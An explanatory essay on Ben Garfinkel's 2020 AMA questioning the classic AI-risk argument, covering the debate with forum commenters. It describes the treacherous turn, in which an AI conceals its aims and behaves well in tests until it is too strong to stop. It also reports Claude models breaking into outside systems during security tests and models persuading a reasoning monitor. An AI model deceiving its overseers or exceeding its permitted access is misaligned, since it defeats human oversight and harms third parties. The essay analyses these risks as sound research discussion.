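# Ben Garfinkel's 2020 AMA on the arguments for AI risk

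## What the AMA was and which argument it questioned

In July 2020 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the University of Oxford, held an AMA ("ask me anything") about why he no longer found the best-known argument for AI catastrophe convincing. In an AMA, readers post questions in the comments and the author answers them there. Garfinkel held his on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main online discussion board of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

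Many effective altruists accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and some had changed careers or given money because they feared that advanced AI could cut that future short. Garfinkel had come to the field the same way. He worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research group that studied humanity's long-run prospects and the dangers to them. Its founder and director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had written *Superintelligence* (2014), the longest statement of the argument that Garfinkel now doubted.

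### The interview and the post

The AMA was prompted by a podcast interview that Howie Lempel, strategy adviser at 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation within the same movement, recorded with Garfinkel in Oxford. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) came out on 9 July 2020 as a recording of more than two and a half hours, with a transcript. Lempel introduced Garfinkel as a 2016 Yale graduate in physics and in mathematics and philosophy, who had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism before joining FHI's Centre for the Governance of AI. AI governance is the study and practice of the rules, institutions and policies that shape how people build and use AI. Garfinkel had just started a doctorate in international relations. Much of his published work concerned security, including a group paper on malicious uses of AI, and he did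 not consider himself a technical researcher.

Garfinkel wrote in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that the episode was recorded "about a year ago". Robert Wiblin, research director at 80,000 Hours, was more exact in the comments under the post. He said the episode came out nine months after the first session, which would have been around October 2019. The release took that long because Lempel and Garfinkel wanted to redo several passages and took a while to be free in the same place, and because 80,000 Hours moved interviews about COVID-19 ahead in the queue. The podcast therefore mostly reflects what Garfinkel thought in 2019, and his comments in the AMA are a better guide to his views in mid-2020. OpenAI had announced the language model GPT-3 in the meantime, and several questioners brought it up.

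The AMA went up within five days of the podcast, judging by a comment timestamped in the first hour of 14 July. Garfinkel attached two slide decks summarising his views, "Potential Existential Risks from Artificial Intelligence" and "Unpacking Classic Arguments for AI Risk", and a longer draft on "fast takeoff", the idea that AI would go very quickly from ordinary to overwhelming ability. He invited questions on anything but said he cared most about AI risk and cause prioritisation, which means deciding which problems should get money and people first. The thread grew to about 140 comments. Some readers wrote long technical challenges, while others asked about economic growth and moral philosophy.

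In his opening post, Garfinkel said he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, but still regarded AI safety (technical work on making AI systems behave as intended) and AI governance as high-priority fields. He could hold both views because the book's argument was only one of several reasons to care about AI. Lempel and colleagues spent roughly the first 45 minutes of the episode on the wider case. AI might make war between great powers more likely, for example if underwater drones could track the submarines that nuclear states rely on to deter attack. It might also fix certain institutions or values in place for a very long time, much as choices in the US constitution still shape American politics. A looser worry was that the failures of today's systems would become more dangerous as the systems gained power.

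Garfinkel also thought that hardly anyone was working on these problems. He was so worried about leaving the wrong impression that he had a remark added to the end of the recording. In it, he estimated that the makers of *The Boss Baby*, a 2017 animated film, had spent more on producing and marketing it than anyone had ever spent on long-term research into AI safety and governance. He said society should spend at least five times what the film cost.

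### The classic argument

Garfinkel used "classic" for the line of argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and in earlier essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He focused on it for several reasons. Bostrom had given it more than a hundred pages, whereas newer arguments rested on a few blog posts or a single paper. One of the newer ones concerned mesa-optimization, in which training produces a system that pursues a different goal from the one it was trained on. The classic argument had also drawn many people into the field, and it was the version that had reached the general public. Reading *Superintelligence* had also first persuaded Garfinkel himself to work on AI.

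Its standard illustration is a story about a paperclip factory. In the version Garfinkel told in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, the factory's owner finds a superintelligent machine on his doorstep, with a slot for a goal. He writes "maximize paperclip production" on a note and puts it through the slot. The machine works out that the best way to do this is to take over all the world's resources and turn them into paperclips, and by then it is too capable for anyone to stop. The story is a simplified version of a longer argument and isn't meant as a forecast. The longer argument differs somewhat from author to author but runs roughly as follows.

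1. One AI system goes from modest to overwhelming ability in a short time. This is the hypothesis of sudden emergence, and the jump has two stages. In the first, the world has only narrow AI programs of little consequence until, within perhaps a day or a month, someone has a single system about as capable as a person at nearly every mental task. Garfinkel mostly meant this stage when he spoke of the "brain in a box" scenario, a phrase he took from Yudkowsky, and he treated what happens next as a separate question. In the second stage, that system becomes far cleverer than any human. Its owners can run it on more computing power, or it can rewrite its own code, and each improvement makes it better at the AI research that produces the next one.

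2. The system's goal could be almost anything. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Defenders of the argument use the thesis to answer a common objection, that a machine clever enough to take over the world would surely realise that nobody wanted so many paperclips. It might realise this perfectly well. Knowing what people want is one thing and wanting it too is another.

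3. Most goals give a capable system reason to seek power. This is instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. More metal, energy and money allow more paperclips, and people who might switch the machine off stand in the way of paperclips. The same reasoning applies to a cleaning robot that cares only about removing dust. Bostrom spends about ten pages of *Superintelligence* on commands that sound harmless and would turn out badly if a powerful agent carried them out literally. From here the argument takes a step about likelihood. If most goals lead to ruin when a sufficiently able system pursues them, then people who build such a system stand a good chance of building a ruinous one.

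4. The system would conceal its aims until nobody could stop it. Bostrom's name for this is the treacherous turn. A machine that wants paperclips, and understands its own position, can predict that its engineers would shut it down or alter it if they knew. It therefore behaves well in every test while it is weak. A safe system would behave well too, so the tests cannot tell the engineers which kind they have.

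5. Its makers must therefore solve alignment before that day comes. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend it to pursue. In what Garfinkel called the "deadline picture", AI grows more capable on its own schedule while a separate group of researchers tries to work out how to give it the right goals. If ability arrives first, the result is an existential catastrophe: human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

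The fifth step, the deadline, needs an assumption that is easy to confuse with the second step, the orthogonality thesis. That thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist. The deadline argument also assumes that engineers make a system capable in one process and give it goals in another, so that progress on capability can outpace progress on goals. Garfinkel called this assumption the process orthogonality thesis and treated it as a separate claim. Someone can accept that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible and still doubt that anyone would build one this way.

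Orthogonality and instrumental convergence are abstract claims about agents in general that someone could defend without knowing how programmers work. Sudden emergence and the deadline are predictions about how AI development will go, and the treacherous turn depends on them more than it may seem to. If abilities grew slowly across many systems, some of the weaker ones would presumably try to deceive their makers and fail, which would give the makers warning. A single abrupt jump would remove those early failures, so much of the argument depends on its first step, sudden emergence.

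### From the 2018 talk to the interview

Garfinkel first raised his doubts publicly in 2018 at EA Global London, part of the main effective altruism conference series. At the time, AI accounted for only about 5% of grants from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the area, and most effective altruists in surveys did not rank it as their top priority. But careers advisers were recommending work on AI and people were switching into it, and he thought it was a good time to ask whether the original reasons still held.

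Garfinkel began with a broader argument than Bostrom's. It holds that the far future matters most, technology will change it enormously, and AI will probably change it more than other technologies, so people should work on AI. He accepted most of the premises but doubted the conclusion. An Englishman in 1780 who somehow knew how important industry would become would still have had no obvious way to improve today's world. A technology's importance doesn't by itself give longtermists leverage, which requires an outcome that could go either way and will last once settled.

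He complained mainly about the state of the literature on catastrophic accidents, which consisted of *Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky's essays and a handful of shorter pieces. Most of it predated the rise of deep learning (training large neural networks on data), which now dominates AI, and it relied on loose concepts such as "optimization power". Hardly any sceptical experts had gone through it point by point. He concluded that the published arguments were not decisive. He also called himself fairly optimistic about AI safety and governance as fields to work in, partly because he thought probably fewer than a hundred people worldwide were working on them with the very long term in mind.

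One commenter on the transcript of Garfinkel's talk thought he had the classic texts slightly wrong, arguing that the story of the goal slot was never a claim about the order in which engineers would work. In the original writings, the jump in ability comes from an AI improving itself, so the AI must already have some goal while it is growing. The correction seems fair as a reading of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but the deadline remains, because the makers still have to get the goal right in time, whether they put it in early or late.

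Wiblin said Garfinkel's 2018 talk "created a stir", and he and his colleagues wanted to know how Garfinkel's thinking had developed since. In 2018 Garfinkel had questioned whether a single system would make a huge leap, and whether anyone would build a capable machine first and choose its goal afterwards. In the interview he developed both doubts in more detail and added a third, about whether disaster is likely just because "most goals" would lead to it. In the talk he had also warned of "justification drift", in which a community keeps its conclusion while its reasons change. When someone asked whether he had seen any, he offered himself as a possible case, because concern about accidents had drawn him to work on AI but by 2018 he gave relatively more weight to political instability.

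### Garfinkel and the institute after 2020

FHI closed in April 2024, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. Garfinkel's group, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), had already left to become an independent non-profit in 2021. GovAI traces its founding to 2018, when the political scientist Allan Dafoe set it up inside FHI. Garfinkel later took over from Dafoe, at first as acting director. He held that title when he recorded *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea in which he returned to the question of how the older arguments for AI risk had held up. GovAI's *Team* page now lists him as executive director. He also does his own research on the security implications of AI and the methodological difficulty of forecasting risks from technology, according to Oxford Martin School's *Ben Garfinkel* profile.

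## Garfinkel's objections to the classic argument and the commenters' replies

Garfinkel's disagreement with the classic argument came down, more than anything else, to how suddenly he expected AI to improve.

### Sudden emergence

In the interview that Lempel and colleagues published, Garfinkel described a future he found more plausible than the brain in a box scenario. Each year, AI systems take over a few more tasks that people can do. Individual systems also gradually become more general, work over longer periods and need less supervision. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it probably already outperforms people at most of those tasks, and many other highly capable systems are in use.

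Gradual change would give people time to prepare and small failures to learn from before large ones became possible. Garfinkel compared this with climate change. Governments are handling it badly, but they are much better off knowing roughly how the climate will shift than they would be if it changed completely overnight.

In the AMA, Garfinkel turned this into a more exact claim about accidents. If AI emerges suddenly, a great deal hangs on a single training run, in which a system might look harmless at the start and take over the world at the end. If progress is gradual, developers carry out countless training runs over several years, for many systems of middling ability, and each run is a chance to notice that a technique is faulty. For AI to wipe out humanity by accident, two things would then have to be true:

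- (a) alignment techniques that look promising still produce systems that would kill everyone, and
- (b) nobody notices that the techniques have serious faults until such a system exists.

Garfinkel thought a method that learns from human preferences would have to be "really terrible" to produce anything close to mass murder, though he allowed that mesa-optimization might be a reason to think otherwise. He expected that if a technique tended to make systems deceptive, people would see failed or minor deceptions first. His confidence in this depended on progress being fairly continuous.

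The argument is weaker than it looks if (a) and (b) tend to occur together. Suppose, for illustration, that (a) has a 10% chance. If (b) has an independent 10% chance, the chance of both is 1%. But a technique might be lethal because it trains systems to hide their faults, and then people would be much less likely to notice in time. If (b) has a 50% chance once (a) is true, the chance of both is 5%.

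A commenter, Elliot, argued that even fairly gradual progress might leave one system in charge. People currently decide how to use narrow AI tools. If a more intelligent and much faster system took over that role, he argued, the system and its tools together would be more powerful, and a rival group that reached the same point a few months later might already be too late. Garfinkel replied that machines would also take over the management of AI tools gradually, so there would be no clear boundary between having artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks) and not having it. He added that smoother progress makes it harder to explain how one group could get far ahead. But he was unsure how "unsmooth" progress would have to be for one group to do so, so Elliot's question about a lead of months never got a definite answer. It deserves one,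 because progress can look gradual over decades and still allow a lead of months.

Elliot also asked whether several misaligned systems would be any safer than one. Garfinkel didn't think so. He wrote that endangered gorillas shouldn't count on warring human communities to balance each other out. He saw the benefit of gradual progress as the chance to learn by trial and error, and thought that spreading power across many systems did little to reduce the risk of misalignment.

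Elliot's other challenge was harder to meet. Developers can train a system only in situations they can set up, and none of those resembles being the most powerful agent on Earth. A small error in the system's goals might therefore show only after it had taken over. Elliot suggested that the real disagreement was about how hard alignment is. Garfinkel said he was mostly asking a different question, which was whether people who don't know how to make a safe robot cleaner or city planner by a given year will unwittingly build a murderous one or go without. Alignment could be very hard and the risk of accidents still low if people could tell that they hadn't solved it. That distinction is fair, but Elliot was describing a case in which they couldn't tell.

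### Goals and abilities

A commenter, EdoArad, asked Garfinkel why he rejected the process orthogonality thesis, the assumption that a system's goals and abilities come from separate processes. Garfinkel loosely defined a system as having the goal of doing X if it is sometimes useful to think of it as trying to do X. Systems come about through a long series of changes, such as programmers' edits to code, a learning algorithm's adjustments to a network, or mutations in a genome. Garfinkel thought that most of these changes affect both what a system can do and what it is trying to do, whereas the thesis implies that they can be sorted fairly cleanly into those that affect one and those that affect the other.

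Garfinkel's main example was a house-cleaning robot trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and a numerical reward makes the successful ones more likely. If its developers rewarded it only for removing dust, that would be a bad goal, since a household also wants its vases intact. But the developers would notice this during training, long before the robot could take over the world and probably before it could turn a door knob.

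Garfinkel granted that goals and abilities can vary independently to some degree. Someone could probably put a minus sign in the right place in the code of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and get a program that tries to lose. It would be worse at losing than Deep Blue was at winning, but still fairly capable. EdoArad thought Deep Blue also counted against Garfinkel's view because its final goal, to win at chess, stayed the same while its abilities grew, and much of that growth came from general advances in computing. Garfinkel replied that better hardware helps many kinds of system, but the goals and abilities of any particular learning agent still develop together during training.

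EdoArad and Garfinkel partly meant different things by "goal". EdoArad meant the reward, which programmers usually fix in advance in reinforcement learning. Garfinkel meant whatever the trained system's behaviour seems to aim at, which changes as the system learns. He doubted that a more formal definition would help, and said there was probably no definitive answer to what his cat's goals were either.

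Another commenter accepted for the sake of argument that goals and abilities develop together, and thought this could make alignment harder. In the classic argument, disaster follows if people can't work out the right goals in time. If goals and abilities develop together, people might know what goals they want and still be unable to install them, because the only process that produces a capable system also produces the wrong goals. They would still face a deadline, and the system would go unbuilt only if everyone held back.

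Garfinkel agreed that this was possible but wasn't very worried. He expected that developers would by then have moved beyond what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the "standard model", in which people write down a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. Nobody can write a formula for a well-kept house or a good novel, so companies that want to sell machines that clean or write have to develop ways for them to learn what people prefer. In that sense some alignment research is also capability research. If the companies failed, the danger of a powerful system with a hand-written objective would be obvious, and "no sane person" would have any incentive to deploy one. States might still build such systems as doomsday weapons, or an apocalyptic group might use one deliberately. He thought both unlikely, partly because early versions would take large amounts of computing power and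 skilled labour, and very few people want to destroy the world.

This reply works best when the builder would suffer from the fault and can see it. One reader pointed out that companies often profit when a system ignores other people's interests, as with recommendation algorithms, automated advertising and stock trading. The owner of a cleaning robot wants the vases intact, but an advertising company may have little reason to correct an algorithm that makes money at its users' expense. The builder may also fail to see the fault. A sane person will not knowingly deploy a lethal system, but might unknowingly deploy one that had passed every test.

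### From power-seeking to catastrophe

Garfinkel accepted that agents with many different goals would have reason to seek power, but he objected to inferring from this that engineers would probably build a dangerous one. In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, he used the example of aeroplane windows. If each window can be open or closed, an aeroplane with n windows has 2ⁿ possible arrangements, and all but one leave at least one window open. Nobody would predict from this that aeroplanes fly with open windows. Counting the possible designs is little help in predicting which one people will choose when they strongly prefer safe ones.

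Elliot replied that competition also affects the choice. An AI that is allowed to gather resources and remove obstacles can achieve more than one that isn't. If many groups are racing, the first to build a power-seeking system therefore has an advantage over the rest, whereas an airline gains no such advantage from an open window.

A commenter called Ofer thought that the argument applied directly to modern machine learning, because an agent trained by deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks) tries to maximise its reward, much like the agents in *Superintelligence*. His example was the algorithm that picks posts for a Facebook user, which he assumed Facebook trains this way to increase engagement. He asked whether this algorithm would also seek power if it had enough computing power. It might, for example, make users depressed because this kept them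 online, but avoid doing so whenever Facebook's engineers were likely to notice.

Garfinkel agreed that instrumental convergence carries over to such agents, but thought that by itself it "at most weakly suggests existential doom". He thought a feed algorithm might cause addiction or political polarisation, but he would be surprised if it became a threat to humanity, even with tremendous amounts of data and computing power. If its reward was the length of one browsing session, it would have no long-run objectives. It could only order a list of posts. To discover an elaborate scheme for manipulating the outside world, it would have to try many strange strategies that mostly earned poor rewards, and people would probably notice before it got very far.

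Ofer replied that Facebook would not want such a short-sighted algorithm. Suppose the feed shows someone a horrible post by a troll. The user spends hours arguing, decides that Facebook is awful and stays away for months. An algorithm that cares only about today's session counts this as a success, while the company has lost a customer. The usual way to make a learning agent care about the future is through the quantity it maximises, the discounted sum of its rewards:

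$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose value. Let each step be a day and the reward be hours spent on the site. Say the troll's post earns 3 hours today and nothing for the next 60 days, while an ordinary feed earns 1 hour on each of those 61 days, and the user behaves the same way afterwards in both cases. The post is worth 3 whatever γ is, because all its reward comes today. The ordinary feed is worth

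$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{60} = \frac{1-\gamma^{61}}{1-\gamma}$$

At γ = 0.5 this is about 2, so the algorithm learns to show the troll's post. At γ = 0.99 it is about 46, easily enough for the algorithm to learn to show the ordinary feed instead. The switch happens at a γ of about two-thirds. At γ = 0.99 an hour of attention a month from now still counts for about three-quarters of an hour today, which must be closer to what that future hour is worth to the company.

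Ofer seems right that commercial pressure pushes towards longer horizons, which he noted holds for many companies whose learning agents act in the real world. This removes one of Garfinkel's reasons for thinking the feed harmless. But a long horizon only gives an agent a reason to plan ahead. It would still need a good understanding of the world and some way to act on it. Ofer expected an agent to gain that understanding with enough training, because understanding the world would help it get more reward. He thought the question was then whether the agent would do something alarming before it was intelligent enough to know that it shouldn't cause alarm, and he didn't think anyone could be very confident either way.

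### What survives of the argument

SammyDMartin, who had written about these arguments before, thought the classic claims about orthogonality, instrumental convergence and eventual fast progress were true and essential to any argument for AI risk, but needed further premises about how people will build AI. He thought earlier writers had mistaken a vague first picture for the whole argument, which he compared to the early days of a scientific field. He asked Garfinkel whether he saw a correct "intuitive core" in the old arguments.

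Garfinkel saw a core in the classic argument that doesn't require a sudden jump. If people build systems more powerful than themselves whose goals differ from theirs, they won't be able to stop those systems from doing things they don't want, and it may be hard to rule out subtle but extremely important differences. He found the same core in *What failure looks like*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, but wasn't sure that anyone could turn it into a rigorous argument.

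In a later comment, Garfinkel added that he didn't think orthogonality or instrumental convergence were false, only "not nearly sufficient" to show a high level of risk. He agreed less with SammyDMartin about fast progress. Whether economic growth will ever speed up greatly is an open question, and the classic argument also needs the speed-up to be sudden, extreme and concentrated in one place. If that is unlikely, the argument has a mistaken premise as well as an incomplete one.

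Asya Bergal, who summarised the episode for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, largely agreed with Garfinkel's criticisms. She thought mesa-optimization was the best current case for AI risk. When a reader called rgb asked where anyone had set that case out properly, she answered "Oh man, I wish", and explained it as clearly as she could. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans pursue many other things, and training might similarly produce AI systems that pursue goals other than the ones they were trained for. She hoped that more powerful systems would provide early demonstrations of the problem. Garfinkel also thought the idea needed more work. He suspected that some systems might have the wrong goals because they were too simple to represent the right ones, and that further training could correct this.

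Bergal also thought it reasonable to start from a non-trivial chance of catastrophe even without a solid argument, because AI resembles a new intelligent species as well as a new technology. When rgb pointed out that orangutans and octopuses are intelligent and harmless, she narrowed the comparison to species more intelligent than humans. No such species has existed, so she was relying on what humans have done to less intelligent animals. That history is a reason for caution but a weak basis for estimating the probability of catastrophe.

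Rohin Shah, who ran the newsletter, also agreed with Garfinkel but noted that he was generalising from current machine learning, while a defender of the classic argument could start from the claim that any superintelligent system must pursue goals. The defender could then reply that if current methods don't produce goal-directed systems, they won't produce superintelligence either. Shah wasn't convinced by this reply.

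### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Garfinkel expected lesser failures to come before catastrophic ones, and some serious but limited failures have since occurred. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Its fuller assessment in September added a fourth case. The test instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the worst case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

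Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task, so this was closer to Garfinkel's trial and error than to the early demonstration of mesa-optimization that Bergal had hoped for. The company simulated the scenario and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

The incidents are less reassuring about how quickly and how well people understand faults once they occur. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The fourth incident happened in January, but the company found it only in August. In July, Anthropic said that Claude seemed to believe it was in a simulation. By September, the company had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.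 A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning persuaded the monitor too.

Garfinkel also assumed that developers would not deploy a system they could see was unsafe. This requires tests that reliably reveal unsafe behavior, and Elliot's worry about that has become more pressing. In Anthropic's simulated version of the scenario, the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic was therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave the same way elsewhere, but its behavior in the test is weaker evidence of whether it is safe or unsafe.

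Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares centre their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) on this worry. They argue that engineers grow AI systems rather than design them, so the systems end up with drives nobody chose. They also argue that all testing happens before a system is strong enough to defeat humanity, so the alignment method has to work the first time a system is that strong. Their argument doesn't treat a system's goal as something added separately from its abilities, so Garfinkel's objection to that separation barely applies to it, though his expectation of useful warnings still does.

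The most relevant evidence on sudden emergence concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Garfinkel found it awkward to apply the idea of self-improvement to machine learning, and Ofer replied that researchers were already using reinforcement learning to design neural networks. In May 2026, the independent evaluator METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for neglecting the possibility that research would accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it. Anthropic had cited a survey of model use, which METR considered little evidence of the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

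Such an acceleration could matter even if it fell far short of a jump within a day or a month. If AI doubled the pace of progress, Elliot's question about a lead of months would become more serious, since a six-month lead would equal a year's lead at the old pace. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes how AI systems might take over AI research inside one company and reach superintelligence within about a year. Kokotajlo had told Garfinkel in the AMA that he was thinking of writing a defence of sudden emergence, and Garfinkel had encouraged him. In the scenario, the company develops a series of increasingly capable models, and its researchers find signs that one of them is misaligned. In the ending where humanity dies, the company carries on anyway because it fears losing its lead to a Chinese rival.

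## Whether the effective altruism community had examined its arguments

A commenter called Halstead asked how so many careful people had come to accept the classic argument if its gaps were as large as Garfinkel thought. Halstead asked whether effective altruists had trusted their own reasoning too much, whether nobody had checked the arguments, or whether everyone had deferred to one another. Garfinkel answered that "something went wrong, epistemically", meaning in how people formed their beliefs, but he wasn't sure what.

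### Two memories of 2017

Garfinkel remembered longtermists feeling strongly, around 2017, that AI risk was by far the most urgent problem. People thought the risk was very high and AGI would probably come soon and suddenly, and they had a low opinion of the existing criticisms. Some wondered whether to encourage anyone to start a PhD in machine learning, since AGI might arrive before they graduated. Garfinkel did not clearly remember his own views at the time and said he might be exaggerating, but he was fairly confident that average views had shifted since. By 2020, people thought AGI was less likely to arrive suddenly or very soon, worried about a wider range of AI problems, and were more eager to spread longtermist effort across several causes.

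He didn't think new evidence could explain the whole shift. Paul Christiano's 2018 post against fast takeoff seemed to have changed many minds, but Garfinkel saw no clear reason why someone couldn't have written it in the mid-2000s. Others had become more optimistic after noticing how much machine learning differs from older AI, in which programmers wrote rules by hand. But machine learning had largely displaced that approach by the time *Superintelligence* came out. And little had happened to suggest that AGI was far off, except that nobody had built it yet. He added that if the newer, calmer views were mistaken, the community had still gone wrong, but more recently.

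That last step is a little hasty, because people who change their minds on first hearing a good argument may have reasoned well both before and after. Their mistake, if they made one, was failing to look for the argument sooner. This fits Garfinkel's suggestion that one cause was that people had put too little effort into criticising the classic argument, or restating it for machine learning, in the few years after *Superintelligence*.

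He also blamed epistemic deference, which means adopting a belief because trusted people hold it, without checking their reasons. Asya Bergal had pointed out that people often underestimated how uncertain and how optimistic the community's prominent members were, so some may have deferred to views that nobody prominent held. Lastly, Garfinkel suggested that many people with less gloomy views had joined the community, though he didn't consider this a very fundamental explanation. He also thought the community might have put about the right amount of money and talent into AI anyway, because so few people were working on it in 2017, but he would be nervous about a good decision based on badly wrong probabilities.

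Max Daniel, who had first talked to researchers in the area in mid-2016, told Garfinkel that most of this didn't match his experience. He remembered the main views of 2020 as already present in 2016, with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on one side, Christiano on the other, and neither especially prominent. He cited several dates in support. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wrote in September 2016 that he had come to take AI risk more seriously. In summer 2017, Daniel heard a lot of talk, including from staff at key organisations, about how something else had replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model". Daniel Dewey published his reservations about some of MIRI's research that summer. Christiano's post, which Garfinkel treated as a turning point, came out only in February 2018.

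These dates show that people disagreed early on, though the disagreement wasn't published until later. They don't show which view most people held. Karnofsky had also become more worried, so his change of mind fits Garfinkel's memory that people were alarmed in 2017 at least as well as it fits Daniel's.

Daniel agreed with Garfinkel about deference and had seen stranger examples of it. In 2016 and to some extent 2017, he had watched people pore over brief, cryptic remarks that had reached them third-hand from a presumed authority. For a while, people around him were excited that "people at OpenAI had short timelines", without knowing which people or how short the timelines were. He thought that most of those involved, himself included, would have done better to take an online course in machine learning.

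Daniel also knew hardly anyone who had majorly changed their mind. He thought that younger people had arrived with backgrounds in machine learning and tended to side with Christiano. Rohin Shah replied that his experience was closer to Garfinkel's, and that Daniel's explanation was wrong about the people Daniel had named. Shah had started in programming languages, Adam Gleave had started in distributed systems, and Garfinkel was in international relations. Shah suspected that they had all turned to machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach. Daniel accepted this and edited his comment.

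Garfinkel and Daniel could both be right about the shift. Suppose 100 people in 2017 gave sudden emergence an average probability of 50%, and then 100 newcomers who gave it 10% joined them. The average would fall to 30% without anyone changing their mind. Garfinkel and Daniel may also have spent their time with different people. Shah seems to have heard the worry about PhDs himself, and guessed that it was more common in the San Francisco Bay Area than in Europe. A few recollections like these can show that some people expressed a view, but not how common it was.

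Asking the same people the same questions every year would help distinguish people changing their minds from people joining or leaving the community. Respondents could also guess what probability of catastrophe the leading figures would give, and comparing those guesses with what the leading figures said themselves would test Bergal's point directly. In the surveys Garfinkel mentioned in his 2018 talk, most effective altruists did not put AI first, which suggests that the mood he remembered never extended much beyond the longtermists.

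Dated documents would help too, because they don't change with hindsight as memories do. For example, MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, from January 2017, replies to an outside critic and discusses in detail whether the core idea is right. At least one leading organisation was therefore arguing about the substance in public, though most of its readers may have taken its answer on trust. Another commenter in Garfinkel's thread suggested looking for particular grants or career changes that had been mistakes and examining how people came to make them. This seems more promising than arguing about the general mood, because grants and job changes leave records.

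### Wei Dai's objection

Garfinkel had also written on one of his slides that if the community had failed to notice important problems with the classic arguments until recently, it should worry about its ability to judge new ones. Wei Dai objected that writers on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky founded, had noticed many of the problems. He linked to four of his own posts and comments as examples. Dai was pessimistic about AI, but for reasons that he thought the classic arguments mostly left out.

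Garfinkel replied that he hadn't meant to say that nobody had noticed. The economist Robin Hanson and the researcher Katja Grace had written good critiques more than a decade earlier, and he had mentioned both in the podcast. He meant that many people, himself included, had become sceptical only in the past two or three years, partly because of new criticisms and better versions of old ones.

Dai was right about the wording of the slide, but his correction makes the history look worse in one way. Flaws that nobody had noticed might simply have been hard to see, but if good critiques had been available for ten years, most people either hadn't read them or hadn't given them enough weight. More criticism won't fix that unless it reaches the people choosing causes and careers.

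### What the scrutiny was for

Garfinkel wanted to reach people who were deciding what to work on or what to fund. He thought that most established safety researchers had already moved away from the picture in *Superintelligence*, and few of them disagreed much when he raised problems with it. The old arguments had more influence on people outside that group. He thought going through the arguments was mainly useful for helping organisations decide how much attention AI deserved compared with other causes, and for helping people early in their careers choose a path.

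He also thought outsiders might take the community more seriously if it admitted where its arguments were weak. Vocal critics such as the psychologist Steven Pinker were mostly answering the classic arguments, so he thought it would help to concede the flaws in those and work out the better ones more clearly. People had already pointed to his 2018 talk in reply to complaints that effective altruists were uncritical about AI. In his view, safety researchers might also choose better projects if they shared a clearer set of threat models, meaning accounts of exactly how a catastrophe would happen. He especially wanted to know how much of the danger depended on mesa-optimization. But he recognised that dwelling on weak arguments could make people worry less than they should.

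Daniel Kokotajlo doubted that any of this would change much. He asked what people would do differently if Garfinkel wrote something that tripled the probability everyone gave to sudden emergence. Garfinkel called sudden emergence one of the biggest cruxes and hoped that such a change would affect how much of the community's attention went to AI, but he had no more concrete picture. Kokotajlo guessed that it should change what people do by no more than about 10%, because they also have to consider what they are good at, how neglected a problem is and whether they can make progress on it, and because some work is useful whether AI emerges suddenly or not. He was working on acausal trade, the idea that agents who can't communicate might still cooperate by predicting each other, and he would have carried on even if his own probability for sudden emergence had fallen to a third.

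A made-up example shows why he might be right. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it emerges suddenly and a 1% chance if it doesn't. Someone who thinks sudden emergence is 5% likely would put the total risk at 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 1.5%. Tripling the 5% to 15% raises the total by roughly 60%, to about 2.4%, which would only persuade people who were already close to switching.

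Still, 10% is a lot for one piece of writing, since it could mean a hundred careers in a community of a thousand. Kokotajlo's better reason for hesitating was that even his best arguments would probably fall well short of tripling people's credence on average, and his work on acausal trade might improve their priorities more. A reader later asked whether he had written the defence of sudden emergence. He said he hadn't, but that comments like that one were moving it up his list.

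### Probabilities without reasons

Misha Yagudin asked whether finding flaws in the case for AI risk should make people trust the community less on other subjects. Garfinkel said it hadn't much affected his views on other existential risks. A commenter called FCCC was harsher, complaining that people on the Forum often wrote things like "I have 80% confidence in this" with nothing to back it up. FCCC thought they were imitating superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, without the reasoning that makes superforecasters' predictions useful.

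Several readers defended the practice. Habryka argued that a bare number is much quicker to give than a full argument, is often useful evidence in itself, and is clearer than a phrase like "pretty sure". Linch wished more people would explain their reasoning but accepted that their time is valuable. He also wanted people to give precise numbers so that others could hold them to account, since it's hard to tell whether a vague prediction was wrong.

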